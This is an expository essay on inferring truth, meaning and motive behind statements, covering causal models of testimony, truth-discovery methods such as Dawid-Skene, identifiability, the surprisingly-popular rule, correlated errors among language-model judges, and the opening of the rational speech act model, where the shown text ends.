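# Inferring the Truth, Meaning and Goals Behind What an Agent Says

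## What it means to explain a statement by hidden causes

When somebody says that a bridge is safe, the listener hears the sentence but can't observe whether the bridge is safe, whether the speaker believes it is, what the speaker means by "safe", or what the speaker hopes to gain by saying so. These all helped produce the sentence, so a listener who knows roughly how speakers come to say things can reason back from the sentence to its causes. Philosophers study this inference under the name of testimony. Developmental psychologists call it epistemic trust and ask how children decide whom to learn from. Statisticians make it when they combine reports from fallible sources, and AI safety researchers have taken it up because people now ask AI systems questions whose answers they cannot check.

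All these fields share the problem that different combinations of hidden causes can produce exactly the same words. A method may therefore find a hidden variable that accounts for everything the speakers said but is neither the truth of the matter nor the speakers' real motive. Much of the difficulty in the subject lies in determining what, if anything, guarantees that the inferred cause is the one the method was meant to find.

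### The causal graph behind an utterance

A causal model consists of a graph and a set of mechanisms. In the graph, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The mechanisms give the probability of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes. For a statement of fact, the state of the world influences the speaker's belief. Belief and goal (the outcome the speaker chooses words to bring about, such as informing or selling) influence the intended meaning, and belief, goal and intended meaning together produce the utterance. In the simple case, no arrow runs from the utterance back to the state of the world, as when a speaker calls a bridge safe. Calling a bank sound is less simple, because the statement may help keep the bank sound.

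Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built a model of this shape to explain how preschool children learn the names of objects from other people. The correct label s and the informant's knowledge k produce the informant's belief b. A knowledgeable informant believes the correct label, and an ignorant one believes a label drawn at random. The belief and the informant's helpfulness h then produce the spoken label ℓ: a helpful informant favours labels that will bring the child to share the belief, and an unhelpful one favours labels that will lead the child away from it. Since the child cannot see the belief, the probability of hearing a given label is an average over all the beliefs the informant might hold:

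P(ℓ | s, k, h) = Σ_b P(ℓ | b, h) · P(b | k, s)

Here P(b | k, s) describes how the informant arrives at a belief, and P(ℓ | b, h) describes how the informant puts it into words. *AutoToM* (2025), a system that infers people's mental states using a language model, applies a cruder version of the second step, in which a speaker probably says what he believes if he wants to help and something else if he wants to hinder.

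The graph of Shafto and colleagues has no node for intended meaning. This is reasonable when the whole message is the name of an object, but other remarks need such a node. *Towards Pragmatic Production Strategies for Natural Language Generation Tasks* (2022) gives the example of someone who says "It never rains in Amsterdam" for comic effect. A listener whose model includes only belief and goal would have to conclude that the speaker is ignorant or lying.

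### Latent variables and posteriors

Every variable in the graph except the utterance is latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly and an observer must infer it from what it causes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the term relative to an agent. Variables the agent can access immediately when it makes a decision are observable, and all others are latent for that agent at that point. The paper uses Neptune as an example. Astronomers inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846.

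"The bridge is safe" is a latent variable with two values, yes and no. Its value is one possible cause of somebody saying that the bridge is safe, but another cause may explain the statement better. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave the example of people who say that the Earth is flat. Their membership of a group with false beliefs explains their words better than the shape of the Earth does. His Scientist AI proposal would train a model to look for explanations of this kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) supports the proposal partly by arguing that one hidden fact can explain many people's statements in many contexts.

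An inference of this kind ends in a posterior, the probability of a hypothesis after conditioning on the data. It depends on the prior, which is the probability of the hypothesis before the data came in, and on the likelihood, which is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) · P(hypothesis) / P(data)

To put made-up numbers on the bridge example, suppose that 60% of bridges are safe. Of the people who talk about bridges, 70% want to inform. They say "safe" with probability 0.95 if the bridge is safe and 0.10 if it is not, because their knowledge is good but imperfect. The other 30% want to sell, and they say "safe" with probability 0.98 whether or not the bridge is safe. A speaker's goal is independent of whether the bridge is safe. A listener could therefore hear "safe" in four cases, one for each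 combination of the speaker's goal and the bridge's safety.

| Bridge | Speaker's goal | Share of all cases | Chance of saying "safe" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | inform | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.3990 |
| safe | sell | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.1764 |
| unsafe | inform | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.0280 |
| unsafe | sell | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.1176 |

The products add up to 0.721, so listeners hear "safe" 72.1% of the time. The two rows with a safe bridge contribute 0.5754 of that, and the posterior that the bridge is safe is 0.5754 / 0.721, or 0.80. The two rows with a seller contribute 0.294, which makes the posterior that the speaker is selling 0.41, up from a prior of 0.30. One word has moved the listener's opinion of the bridge and of the speaker at the same time. (Had the speaker called the bridge unsafe, the probability of a seller would have dropped to 0.02,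 since sellers almost never say that.)

Suppose we then learn that the bridge is unsafe. Only the last two rows remain possible, and the probability that the speaker was selling rises to 0.1176 / 0.1456, or 0.81. We have learned nothing new about the speaker directly, but a safe bridge would have been enough to explain the word, and without that explanation the sales motive becomes more likely. Had the bridge proved safe, the probability would have fallen back to 0.31. The speaker's goal and the bridge's condition were independent before anyone spoke, but they become dependent once we know what was said, because both influence the utterance.

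### Honest and truthful

Even after the bridge proves unsafe, there is still a 0.19 probability that the speaker wanted to inform and was wrong. Such a speaker was honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues call an answer about a variable Y truthful if it states the actual value of Y, and honest if it states the value that the speaker's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the speaker has observed.

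They illustrate the gap with two football referees who rely on their linesmen's reports to rule on offside. The first referee's linesmen are right 99% of the time, but on this occasion they wrongly report that a player is offside, and the referee repeats the call. He says what he believes, on good grounds, but it is false. The second referee's linesmen are never wrong, but he is convinced that they have taken bribes. When they correctly report that a goal is onside, he discounts the report and rules it offside. He is also honest, since he believes they were bribed, but his ruling is wrong.

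Nobody in the trusting referee's position could have done better without more information. The suspicious referee had all the information he needed but lacked a good causal model, because his had no arrow from the player's position to the linesmen's report. Friedl and colleagues prove that when both faults are absent, meaning that an agent's observations suffice to single out the truth and the agent is capable enough, its best guesses are always correct and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. This holds in almost all environments of the type they study. The two conditions are demanding, and a listener usually cannot tell whether a speaker meets them.

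Honesty applies to policies as well as to single answers, and a policy is honest only if every answer it produces is honest. If a seller believes the bridge is safe and says so, the answer is honest even if the policy that produced it is not. The listener learns little from the answer when the seller would have said much the same about an unsafe bridge.

### Why one reliability score is not enough

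The fraction of a speaker's claims that turn out true combines two causes of error that behave differently. In the bridge example, an informer's errors come from mistaken beliefs, while a seller's come from saying something other than what he believes. If every speaker had perfect knowledge of bridges but kept the same goals, hearing "safe" would support a safe bridge with probability 0.84, only slightly above the original 0.80. If knowledge stayed imperfect but every speaker wanted to inform, the probability would be 0.93. A speaker's track record does not show which of these changes would help, and it is a poor guide to what a seller will say once he no longer has anything to sell.

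Children appear to distinguish a speaker's knowledge from the speaker's intent by the age of four. In an experiment by Mascaro and Sperber, a puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a candy, and then pointed to a cup. Four-year-olds always followed the pointing at first. When the experimenter warned them that the puppet was a "big liar", they chose the other cup about 77% of the time. The puppet's knowledge was the same in both conditions, so a child who tracked only knowledge would have had no reason to switch. With two cups, a liar who knows where the candy is provides more useful information than a well-meaning speaker who doesn't. Shafto and colleagues modeled this experiment using both knowledge and intent. Across four sets of experiments, their model correlated with the children's choices at 0.82, and models with only one of the two variables could not account for the results.

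The model's fit to the liar experiment is less impressive than the overall figure suggests, because Shafto and colleagues chose the priors for that experiment by hand to match what the children had heard. Three-year-olds went on trusting the puppet. Shafto and colleagues reproduced this by raising the model's prior expectation of helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.9, but they concede that some three-year-olds may just not know what "liar" means. Later modelling by Eaves and Shafto (2017) over a wider age range also suggests that reasoning about intent develops with age, while reasoning about knowledge barely changes.

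Adults also give a statement less weight when the speaker may have an ulterior motive. *Under the Influence* (2026) reviews evidence that people find research less credible once they learn it was privately funded, and that a Bayesian model in which the listener reasons about the adviser's mind best describes this discounting. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) gives the standard argument that anyone can easily claim competence or goodwill, so such claims carry little information when the speaker's interests may differ from the listener's.

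Exactly how a listener should model reliability remains unsettled. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021) compared the prominent Bayesian proposals and found that they differ subtly in their assumptions and resulting behaviour.

### What the speaker would say if the goal changed

So far the bridge model has only been a device for computing probabilities, and a sufficiently large table of correlations could do the same job. The arrows earn their keep when something changes. An intervention sets a variable from outside, as opposed to observing the value that it happens to take. Formally, a causal model writes the joint probability of all its variables as a product with one factor per mechanism. With s for the bridge, g for the goal, b for the belief and u for the utterance (and with "safe" taken to have one meaning), the product is

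P(s, g, b, u) = P(s) · P(g) · P(b | s) · P(u | b, g)

Intervening on the goal removes the factor P(g), sets g to a chosen value and leaves every other factor unchanged. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) writes the resulting probability of the utterance as P(u | do(g)) to distinguish it from P(u | g), the probability of the utterance among speakers who are merely observed to have that goal.

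In the original example, speakers who want to inform say "safe" 61% of the time, and the overall rate would also be 61% if a regulator made everyone want to inform. Now suppose the owners of bad bridges hire more salesmen, so that 20% of speakers are selling when the bridge is safe and 45% when it is unsafe. The overall share of sellers is still 30%, but informers are now more likely to be talking about a safe bridge, so they say "safe" 68% of the time. Making everyone an informer would still bring the overall rate to 61%, because it would not change which bridges are safe. The correlation between goals and words would therefore give a wrong estimate of the regulator's effect.

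The right answer comes from calculating the rate separately for safe and unsafe bridges and weighting each by how common that kind of bridge is. This is Pearl's formula for a common cause: Σ_s P(u | g, s) · P(s). The graph justifies the formula, but Pearl notes that no data could refute the assumptions of a three-variable graph like this one, where every pair of variables is joined, and the answer depends entirely on those assumptions. A question about one particular speaker, such as whether this salesman would have called this bridge safe if he had wanted to inform, is harder still because it is a counterfactual. For that, Pearl requires equations that specify how each individual outcome comes about, in addition to the probabilities of outcomes in general.

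### When the words do not fix the causes

All the posteriors above treated the share of sellers and the share of safe bridges as known. A listener who has to learn these shares from the statements themselves may be unable to, however many they hear, because the shares may not be identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observable data, together with the model's assumptions, fixes it uniquely. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, state this precisely by requiring that any two different parameter values θ and θ′ give different distributions of the observed variables. This definition assumes that the observer already knows the distribution exactly, so more data cannot separate two parameter values that share it.

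In the bridge example, the listener observes only one number, the 72.1% rate of "safe". In a world without sellers where 73.1% of bridges are safe, informers would say "safe" at a rate of 0.731 × 0.95 + 0.269 × 0.10, which is also 72.1%. A range of other worlds would produce the same rate.

| Sellers | Safe bridges | Rate of "safe" | Probability that a bridge called safe is safe | Rate of "safe" if everyone were an informer |
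|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 72.1% | 0.96 | 72.1% |
| 30% | 60.0% | 72.1% | 0.80 | 61.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.1% | 0.57 | 46.2% |
| 70.6% | 0% | 72.1% | 0 | 10.0% |

The words are equally common in every row, but the degree of trust they deserve ranges from near certainty to none. The effect of an intervention varies just as widely. *Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* (2014) gives another example, a network with one hidden yes-or-no variable in which two parameter settings produce identical observable data but different causal effects.

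One observed rate cannot determine two unknowns, but even having more observed quantities than unknowns does not guarantee that the unknowns can be determined. Allman and colleagues cite a model by Goodman with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations. It has 14 parameters, and distributions over the observations can vary in 15 dimensions. The distributions the model can produce form a set with only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings produce each typical distribution.

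A model with hidden classes also has an ambiguity that no amount of observation of this kind removes. Swapping the names of the classes, and their probabilities with them, leaves every observable quantity unchanged. Statisticians call this label swapping. Allman and colleagues treat it as mostly harmless, since someone who sorts bacteria into two unknown types does not mind which is type one. It is less harmless when the two classes are "true" and "false", because a model may divide statements perfectly without determining which class contains the true ones.

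Breaking such ties takes an anchor, which is outside information that settles which reading is intended. Here, inspecting bridges that speakers have called safe would work, because about 4% of them prove unsafe in the world without sellers and about 20% in the original one. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, point out that judging informants by their accuracy requires a track record and independent knowledge of the truth, and that a learner who meets a stranger in an unfamiliar field has neither. The children they tested, aged 4 to 11, relied instead on how much a speaker says, and preferred an informant who claimed that "a dibleur is a bird" to one who said only that a dibleur is a dibleur. A confident seller could easily supply that cue to competence. If nobody can inspect the bridge, a listener can at least ask more speakers about it and see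 how often they agree.

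## Recovering the truth from several sources that disagree

When several inspectors report on the same bridges, the pattern of their agreements is evidence of how reliable each inspector is. The simplest version of the problem leaves out meaning and motive, so its only latent variables are the truth of each claim and the reliability of each source, which is how likely the source is to assert a claim when it is true and when it is false. The listener knows neither at the start. Given the reliabilities, they could infer the probable truths with Bayes' rule, and given the truths, they could estimate the reliabilities by counting each source's mistakes.

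### Estimating truths and reliabilities together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the true responses and the observers' error rates together. They were working on patient records, where observers make errors and the patient's true response may not be available to check them against.

In their model, each item i (a patient, or a bridge) belongs to a true category that nobody observes. A share π_k of all items belongs to category k. Source j reports category l with probability θ_j(l | k) when the truth is k, and these probabilities make up the source's error matrix. Once the truth is fixed, the sources err independently of each other. The probability of all the reports y_ij on one item is therefore

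P(reports on item i) = Σ_k π_k · Π_j θ_j(y_ij | k)

The estimation alternates between two steps until the estimates stop changing. The E-step uses the current error matrices to compute the probability that each category is the true one for each item. The M-step uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error matrices and the shares π_k. The crowdsourcing company Toloka implements this method to combine its workers' answers.

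In a made-up example, half the bridges in a large set are safe, and three inspectors report on every bridge. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carla 70%, whether or not the bridge is safe, and their mistakes are independent. Somebody who sees only the reports finds that all three agree on 51% of the bridges. Ana disagrees with both of the others on 11%, Ben on 15% and Carla on 23%.

Taking the majority verdict as the provisional truth gives estimated accuracies of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.77. The estimates for Ben and Carla are too high because their votes helped to form the majority. One more round of the two steps gives 0.88, 0.82 and 0.72, and further rounds approach the correct 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "a slow but sure way" of reaching the estimates.

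Even if we know exactly how accurate each inspector is, we can't be certain about individual bridges. If all three inspectors call a bridge safe, the probability that it is safe is 0.99. If Ana calls it safe and the other two call it unsafe, the probability is 0.49. Choosing the more probable verdict for every bridge gives the right answer 90.2% of the time, which is barely better than always accepting Ana's verdict.

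Computer scientists call this task truth discovery when the sources are websites, databases or crowdworkers. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), Li, Gao and colleagues found the same circular principle throughout the field: methods rate a source as highly reliable if it provides true information, and count information as true if reliable sources support it.

### Why three sources are enough

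A circular procedure could settle on an answer that fits the reports and is still wrong. Whether that can happen depends on whether the reliabilities are identifiable. Nötzel and Swetly (2014), in *Deducing Truth from Correlation*, proved that they are, apart from a renaming of the categories, under these conditions:

- At least three sources report on the same items, and their errors are independent given the truth.
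- The sources choose from as many possible answers as the truth has, a number L.
- Each of the L true answers occurs with positive probability.
- Each source's error matrix is invertible.

The distribution of the reports then determines the share of each true answer and every source's error matrix, up to the L! ways of renaming the true answers. Allman, Matias and Rhodes had earlier used a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about three-way arrays to prove a broader result of this kind.

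For yes-or-no claims, a source's error matrix is invertible if the source says "yes" at different rates for true and false claims. The bridge seller who said "safe" 98% of the time regardless of the bridge fails this condition. A consistent liar meets it, and so does an inspector who is only slightly better than chance, because the theorem requires reports to be correlated with the truth, however weakly.

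The result fails with two sources. Whatever Ana and Ben report, an observer can assume that Ana is always right and every disagreement is Ben's mistake, or the reverse, and both assumptions fit the reports perfectly. There are also too many unknowns. Two sources answering yes-or-no questions leave five unknowns (the share of questions whose true answer is yes, and two error rates for each source) but only three independent observable quantities, whereas three sources leave seven of each.

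Goodman's model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations showed that equal counts are not a proof. The model does not contradict the theorem, because its observations have fewer possible values than the hidden variable. Nötzel and Swetly describe a related failure that they call a perfect conspiracy. If bridges can be sound, cracked or corroded, and every inspector treats cracked and corroded bridges exactly alike, their reports look as if bridges had only two conditions, and adding more such inspectors would not reveal the third.

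The inspectors' accuracies can be derived by hand. Let t be +1 for a safe bridge and −1 for an unsafe one, and code each inspector's report x in the same way. Ana's report is x_A = t · e_A, where e_A is +1 when she is right and −1 when she is wrong. The mean of e_A is

a_A = 2 × accuracy − 1

which is 0.8 for Ana, 0.6 for Ben and 0.4 for Carla. Multiplying two inspectors' reports makes the unknown truth disappear, because t² is always 1:

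x_A · x_B = t² · e_A · e_B = e_A · e_B

Since the errors are independent, the mean of this product is m_AB = a_A · a_B. Anyone can compute m_AB from the reports alone, as it equals twice the rate of agreement minus 1. Here Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the bridges, Ana and Carla on 66%, and Ben and Carla on 62%, so the three means are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Dividing cancels Ben and Carla:

a_A² = m_AB × m_AC / m_BC = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

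Taking the positive root gives a_A = 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.90. The same calculation for the others gives a_B² = 0.36 and a_C² = 0.16, so their accuracies are 0.80 and 0.70. These steps don't require half of the bridges to be safe. But when half are, each inspector calls half the bridges safe regardless of accuracy, so the rates of agreement contain all the information the reports give about accuracy.

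### Why somebody still has to check a claim

The square root also has a negative value. If the a's are −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, the products are still 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Ana is then right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Carla 30%, and the safe and unsafe bridges swap labels. The positive and negative solutions are the two namings the theorem allows when L = 2, so "all three are mostly right" and "all three are mostly wrong" fit the reports equally well.

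In practice, the starting point usually determines the choice. Li and colleagues note that most methods begin by giving every source equal weight, so the result may depend on what the majority claims. That is reasonable when most sources are good, but in one information-extraction task they cite, 62% of the true responses came from only one or two of the 18 systems.

Checking one bridge can be enough to choose between the two readings of the inspectors' reports. Suppose somebody examines a bridge and finds that all three inspectors described it correctly. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under the favourable reading and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 under the other, so the check favours the first by 84 to 1. Li and colleagues also report that even a small set of known truths can improve truth-discovery methods.

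The need for an anchor is easy to overlook. To illustrate how truth discovery can beat a majority vote, Li and colleagues use three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians:

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
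| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |

Source 2 is right about everyone, and in the survey's example, truth discovery follows it on Obama against the other two sources. But the pattern of agreement is the same for Sources 2 and 3. They agree with each other on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt, and each agrees with Source 1 once, Source 2 on Washington and Source 3 on Obama. Agreement alone therefore gives just as much reason to trust Source 3 and conclude that Washington was born in Maryland, Gandhi in Mumbai and Obama in Kenya. Readers can see that Source 2 deserves the trust because they already know where some of these people were born.

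### When one source copies another

The independence condition can fail without any sign of trouble in the reports. Suppose Carla stops inspecting bridges and repeats whatever Ben says. Ben and Carla now always agree, so m_BC is 1, and Ana's agreement with Carla becomes the same as her agreement with Ben. The formula gives

a_A² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 1 = 0.2304, so a_A = 0.48

a_B² = 0.48 × 1 / 0.48 = 1, so a_B = 1

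and the same for Carla as for Ben. The method rates both of them as perfect and cuts Ana, the best inspector, from 0.90 to 0.74. Partial copying is enough to put them in the wrong order.

| What Carla does | True accuracy of Ana, Ben, Carla | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges for herself | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 |
| Copies Ben half the time | 0.90, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.78, 0.93, 0.86 |
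| Always copies Ben | 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.74, 1.00, 1.00 |

The value 0.74 is the rate at which Ana agrees with Ben. The method has found a hidden variable that accounts for all the reports exactly, but that variable is Ben's opinion, not the state of the bridge. Data from more bridges would make the wrong estimates more precise without correcting them. Anyone who relied on these estimates would be right 80% of the time, which is less often than Ana is.

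In *Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Robust and Fast Latent Truth Discovery*, Broelemann, Gottron and Kasneci (2018) explicitly assume that the truth should be the main hidden factor behind sources' claims, because the sources aim to be correct. They therefore train a small neural network with one hidden unit on the claims of many sources and expect that unit to represent the truth. They acknowledge that real sources often copy each other and report that their method still performs well on such data. It may well do so when copying is limited, but the main hidden factor behind Ben and Carla's claims is the opinion they share.

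A fourth inspector would at least expose the problem. Suppose Dev is independent and right 70% of the time. If nobody copied, the products m_AB × m_CD, m_AC × m_BD and m_AD × m_BC would all be equal, because each is the product of the same four a's. When Carla copies Ben, they are 0.115, 0.115 and 0.32, so some of the inspectors must be dependent. But the reports fit two explanations. Either Ben and Carla share an opinion, or they are always right while Ana and Dev tend to make the same mistakes.

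Methods for detecting copying look for sources that make many of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are strong evidence of copying when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthplaces. They are weaker evidence for yes-or-no claims, where any two sources that err on the same claim give the same wrong answer. Finding shared mistakes also requires some idea of which claims are mistaken, so the methods that Li and colleagues review estimate the copying and the truths together, round by round. Li and colleagues add that this evidence becomes ineffective when the copied source is a good one, since there are few mistakes to share.

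### What a source's accuracy leaves out

Even a correct estimate of a source's accuracy does not explain why the source errs. Li and colleagues describe a probabilistic model in which "reliability" can mean, depending on the application, the probability that the source asserts the truth, that it both knows and tells the truth, or that it intends to tell the truth.

The difference is easy to calculate for yes-or-no claims. Suppose Ben knows the state of a bridge with probability k and guesses at random otherwise. He intends to tell the truth with probability h, and when he doesn't, he says the opposite of what he believes. A reversed guess is still a guess, so his accuracy is k·h + (1 − k)/2, and

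a_B = 2 × accuracy − 1 = k · (2h − 1)

The three-source method recovers a_B = 0.6, but many pairs of k and h have this product. Ben may know the state of 60% of the bridges and always be honest, or he may know the state of every bridge and lie about one in five. His reports and their agreements with everybody else's have the same distribution in both cases.

Separating knowledge from intent requires claims on which the two vary differently. Suppose Ben has no reason to lie about public bridges and knows his employer's bridges equally well. If he is right about 90% of the public bridges, his k is 0.8. If he is right about only 70% of his employer's bridges, then 0.4 = 0.8 × (2h − 1), so h is 0.75. Both assumptions come from outside the reports. Some truth-discovery methods partly address this by estimating a separate reliability for each group of claims, and one records a source's bias, meaning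 how far it tends to support a favoured position.

### Asking people what others will answer

All these methods need sources that report on many claims. For a single question, there is no record of how often the sources agree, and a majority vote fails if most people share a misconception. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that proves more popular than people predicted.

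One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is better known. According to figures McCoy gave in an interview reported by RetailWire, about a third of a group of MIT students correctly answered "no", while the group had expected only 23% to do so. "No" lost the vote but was surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it.

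A small model shows why this works. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people (an invented figure) would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and that two thirds would if it were not. Each person starts by considering the two possibilities equally likely, then updates on their own impression. Those who lean towards "yes" raise the probability that Philadelphia is the capital to 0.57 and predict that 80% will say "yes". Those who lean towards "no" lower it to 0.23 and predict 72%. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, two thirds of the crowd belong to the first group, and the average prediction is 77% for "yes" and 23% for "no", while 33% actually say "no".

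The particular numbers matter little. Each person's prediction is a weighted average of the "yes" shares in the two possible worlds, so it falls between 67% and 90%. The actual share is the real world's 67%, which is below all the predictions. If Philadelphia had been the capital, the actual share would have been 90%, and "yes" would have been surprisingly popular.

The respondents' predictions supply the outside information that the reports of Ana, Ben and Carla lacked. The observer can use them to work out how often people would give each answer in each possible world, and so which world produced the votes. The method therefore depends on the respondents understanding how answers relate to the truth. It would fail if everyone had been fooled and nobody suspected it. Prelec and colleagues prove that, under what they consider reasonable assumptions about voters, the rule gives the best answer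 and choosing the most popular or most confident answer fails. MIT News reported that in their tests the rule made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence.

The rule grew out of a method for encouraging honesty. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, wanted people to report opinions and experiences that nobody could check. He scored each answer by

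log (actual share of the answer / geometric mean of its predicted shares)

In the made-up crowd above, "no" earns about +0.40 and "yes" about −0.15 (using natural logarithms). Respondents who expect the others to answer honestly maximise their expected score by giving their real opinion, even if they think it is a minority view. This guarantees that answers are honest but not that they are true, and it does not cover a group that has agreed in advance to lie.

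### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use several language models as judges, for example to decide which of two answers is better, and take a majority vote. Whether the independence condition holds therefore matters in practice, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that language models violate it badly.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Errors coincided more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Truth-discovery methods that treat a shared false answer as evidence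 of copying would flag many of these pairs as copying, although no model had seen another's answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in more recent systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each judged pairs of answers with 91–93% accuracy. The average correlation ρ between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise:

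n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.21 and an effective size of about 3.5 independent judges. Adding smaller models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok had the most accurate majority vote on that dataset, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. A larger effective size therefore does not by itself make the verdict more accurate.

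In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how correlated errors affect a panel's verdicts. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct label. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

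The Dawid–Skene method did not fix this. On the same items it scored 70.7%, slightly below the majority vote. On a dataset about choosing the likelier explanation, it scored 89.5%, against 88.7% for the majority vote. The example of Ben and Carla gives reason to expect this, since the method treats agreement among models that share a misconception as evidence of their reliability. Kohli's reference labels are also opinions, and on ambiguous sentences a shared "error" may be a defensible reading. But even on sentences where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

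Legal questions with fixed answers gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions and concludes that the group "knows" the answer. That inference is weak because 15 independent random guesses at a four-option question would include the correct answer 98.7% of the time.

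The causes of the shared errors are less clear than their size. In Kohli's data, hard questions explain only about 7% of the shortfall by the main estimate. Shared evidence can matter when models look things up. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among three models, and traced joint failures largely to ambiguous, incomplete or misleading search results. How the judge works may not matter much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

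Some newer methods add a second latent variable for whatever the judges share. *JABER* (2026) jointly estimates whether an existing label is correct and whether the judges share a persistent bias. An earlier method, CARE, separates the quality of an answer from other factors that sway several judges at once. Kohli expects such methods to run into the same limit but did not test them. They also bring back a version of the problem of names, because there must be some way to tell which latent variable is quality and which is bias.

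Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. On eight outside datasets, their procedure for choosing a voting rule from such examples selected the plain majority every time, so it checked the vote but did not improve it. For the bridge inspectors, a few well-chosen checks would accomplish much more. Ana and Ben disagree about 26% of the bridges, and Ana is right in 69% of those cases. A single disputed bridge where Ana is right refutes the estimate that Ben is infallible, and examining three disputed bridges would have a 97% chance of finding one.

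## How a listener infers meaning and motive from one remark

A listener who hears one remark has no other reports to compare it with, but usually has some idea of what else the speaker could have said. If a teacher says some of the class passed an exam, most people conclude that some failed, although the sentence would also be true if everybody had passed. They reason that a teacher who knew everybody had passed would probably have said so.

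### What a speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of this inference in a 1957 paper. He argued that a speaker means something by a remark if he intends the listener to believe it, and to do so because the listener recognises that intention. Someone who drops B's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to suspect B, but he hasn't told the detective anything, and his plan fails if the detective notices what he is trying to do. Someone who says "B did it" also wants the detective to suspect B, but he needs the detective to recognise that intention. A speaker therefore wants the listener to recognise what he means, but he may want to hide his motive for having it believed.

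Grice later explained how listeners get from the words to the intended meaning. He assumed that people in a conversation cooperate by giving as much information as the conversation requires. "Some" gives less information than "all", so a cooperative speaker who says "some" must have a reason for avoiding "all", most likely that it would be false. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker suggests in this way without stating it. The speaker can add "in fact, they all did", which cancels the implicature without contradicting what he said.

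Grice assumes that the speaker is cooperative and does not say how confident the listener should be. A probabilistic model can measure that confidence and relax the assumption of cooperation.

### The rational speech act model

In 2012, Frank and Goodman turned Grice's reasoning into a calculation. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) states their rational speech act (RSA) model as three rules, each built on the one before. Here w is a possible state of the world, u is an utterance, and ∝ means "proportional to".

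Literal listener: L0(w | u) ∝ [u is true in w] · P(w)

Speaker: S(u | w) ∝ exp(α · ln L0(w | u)) = L0(w | u)^α

Pragmatic listener: L1(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) · P(w)

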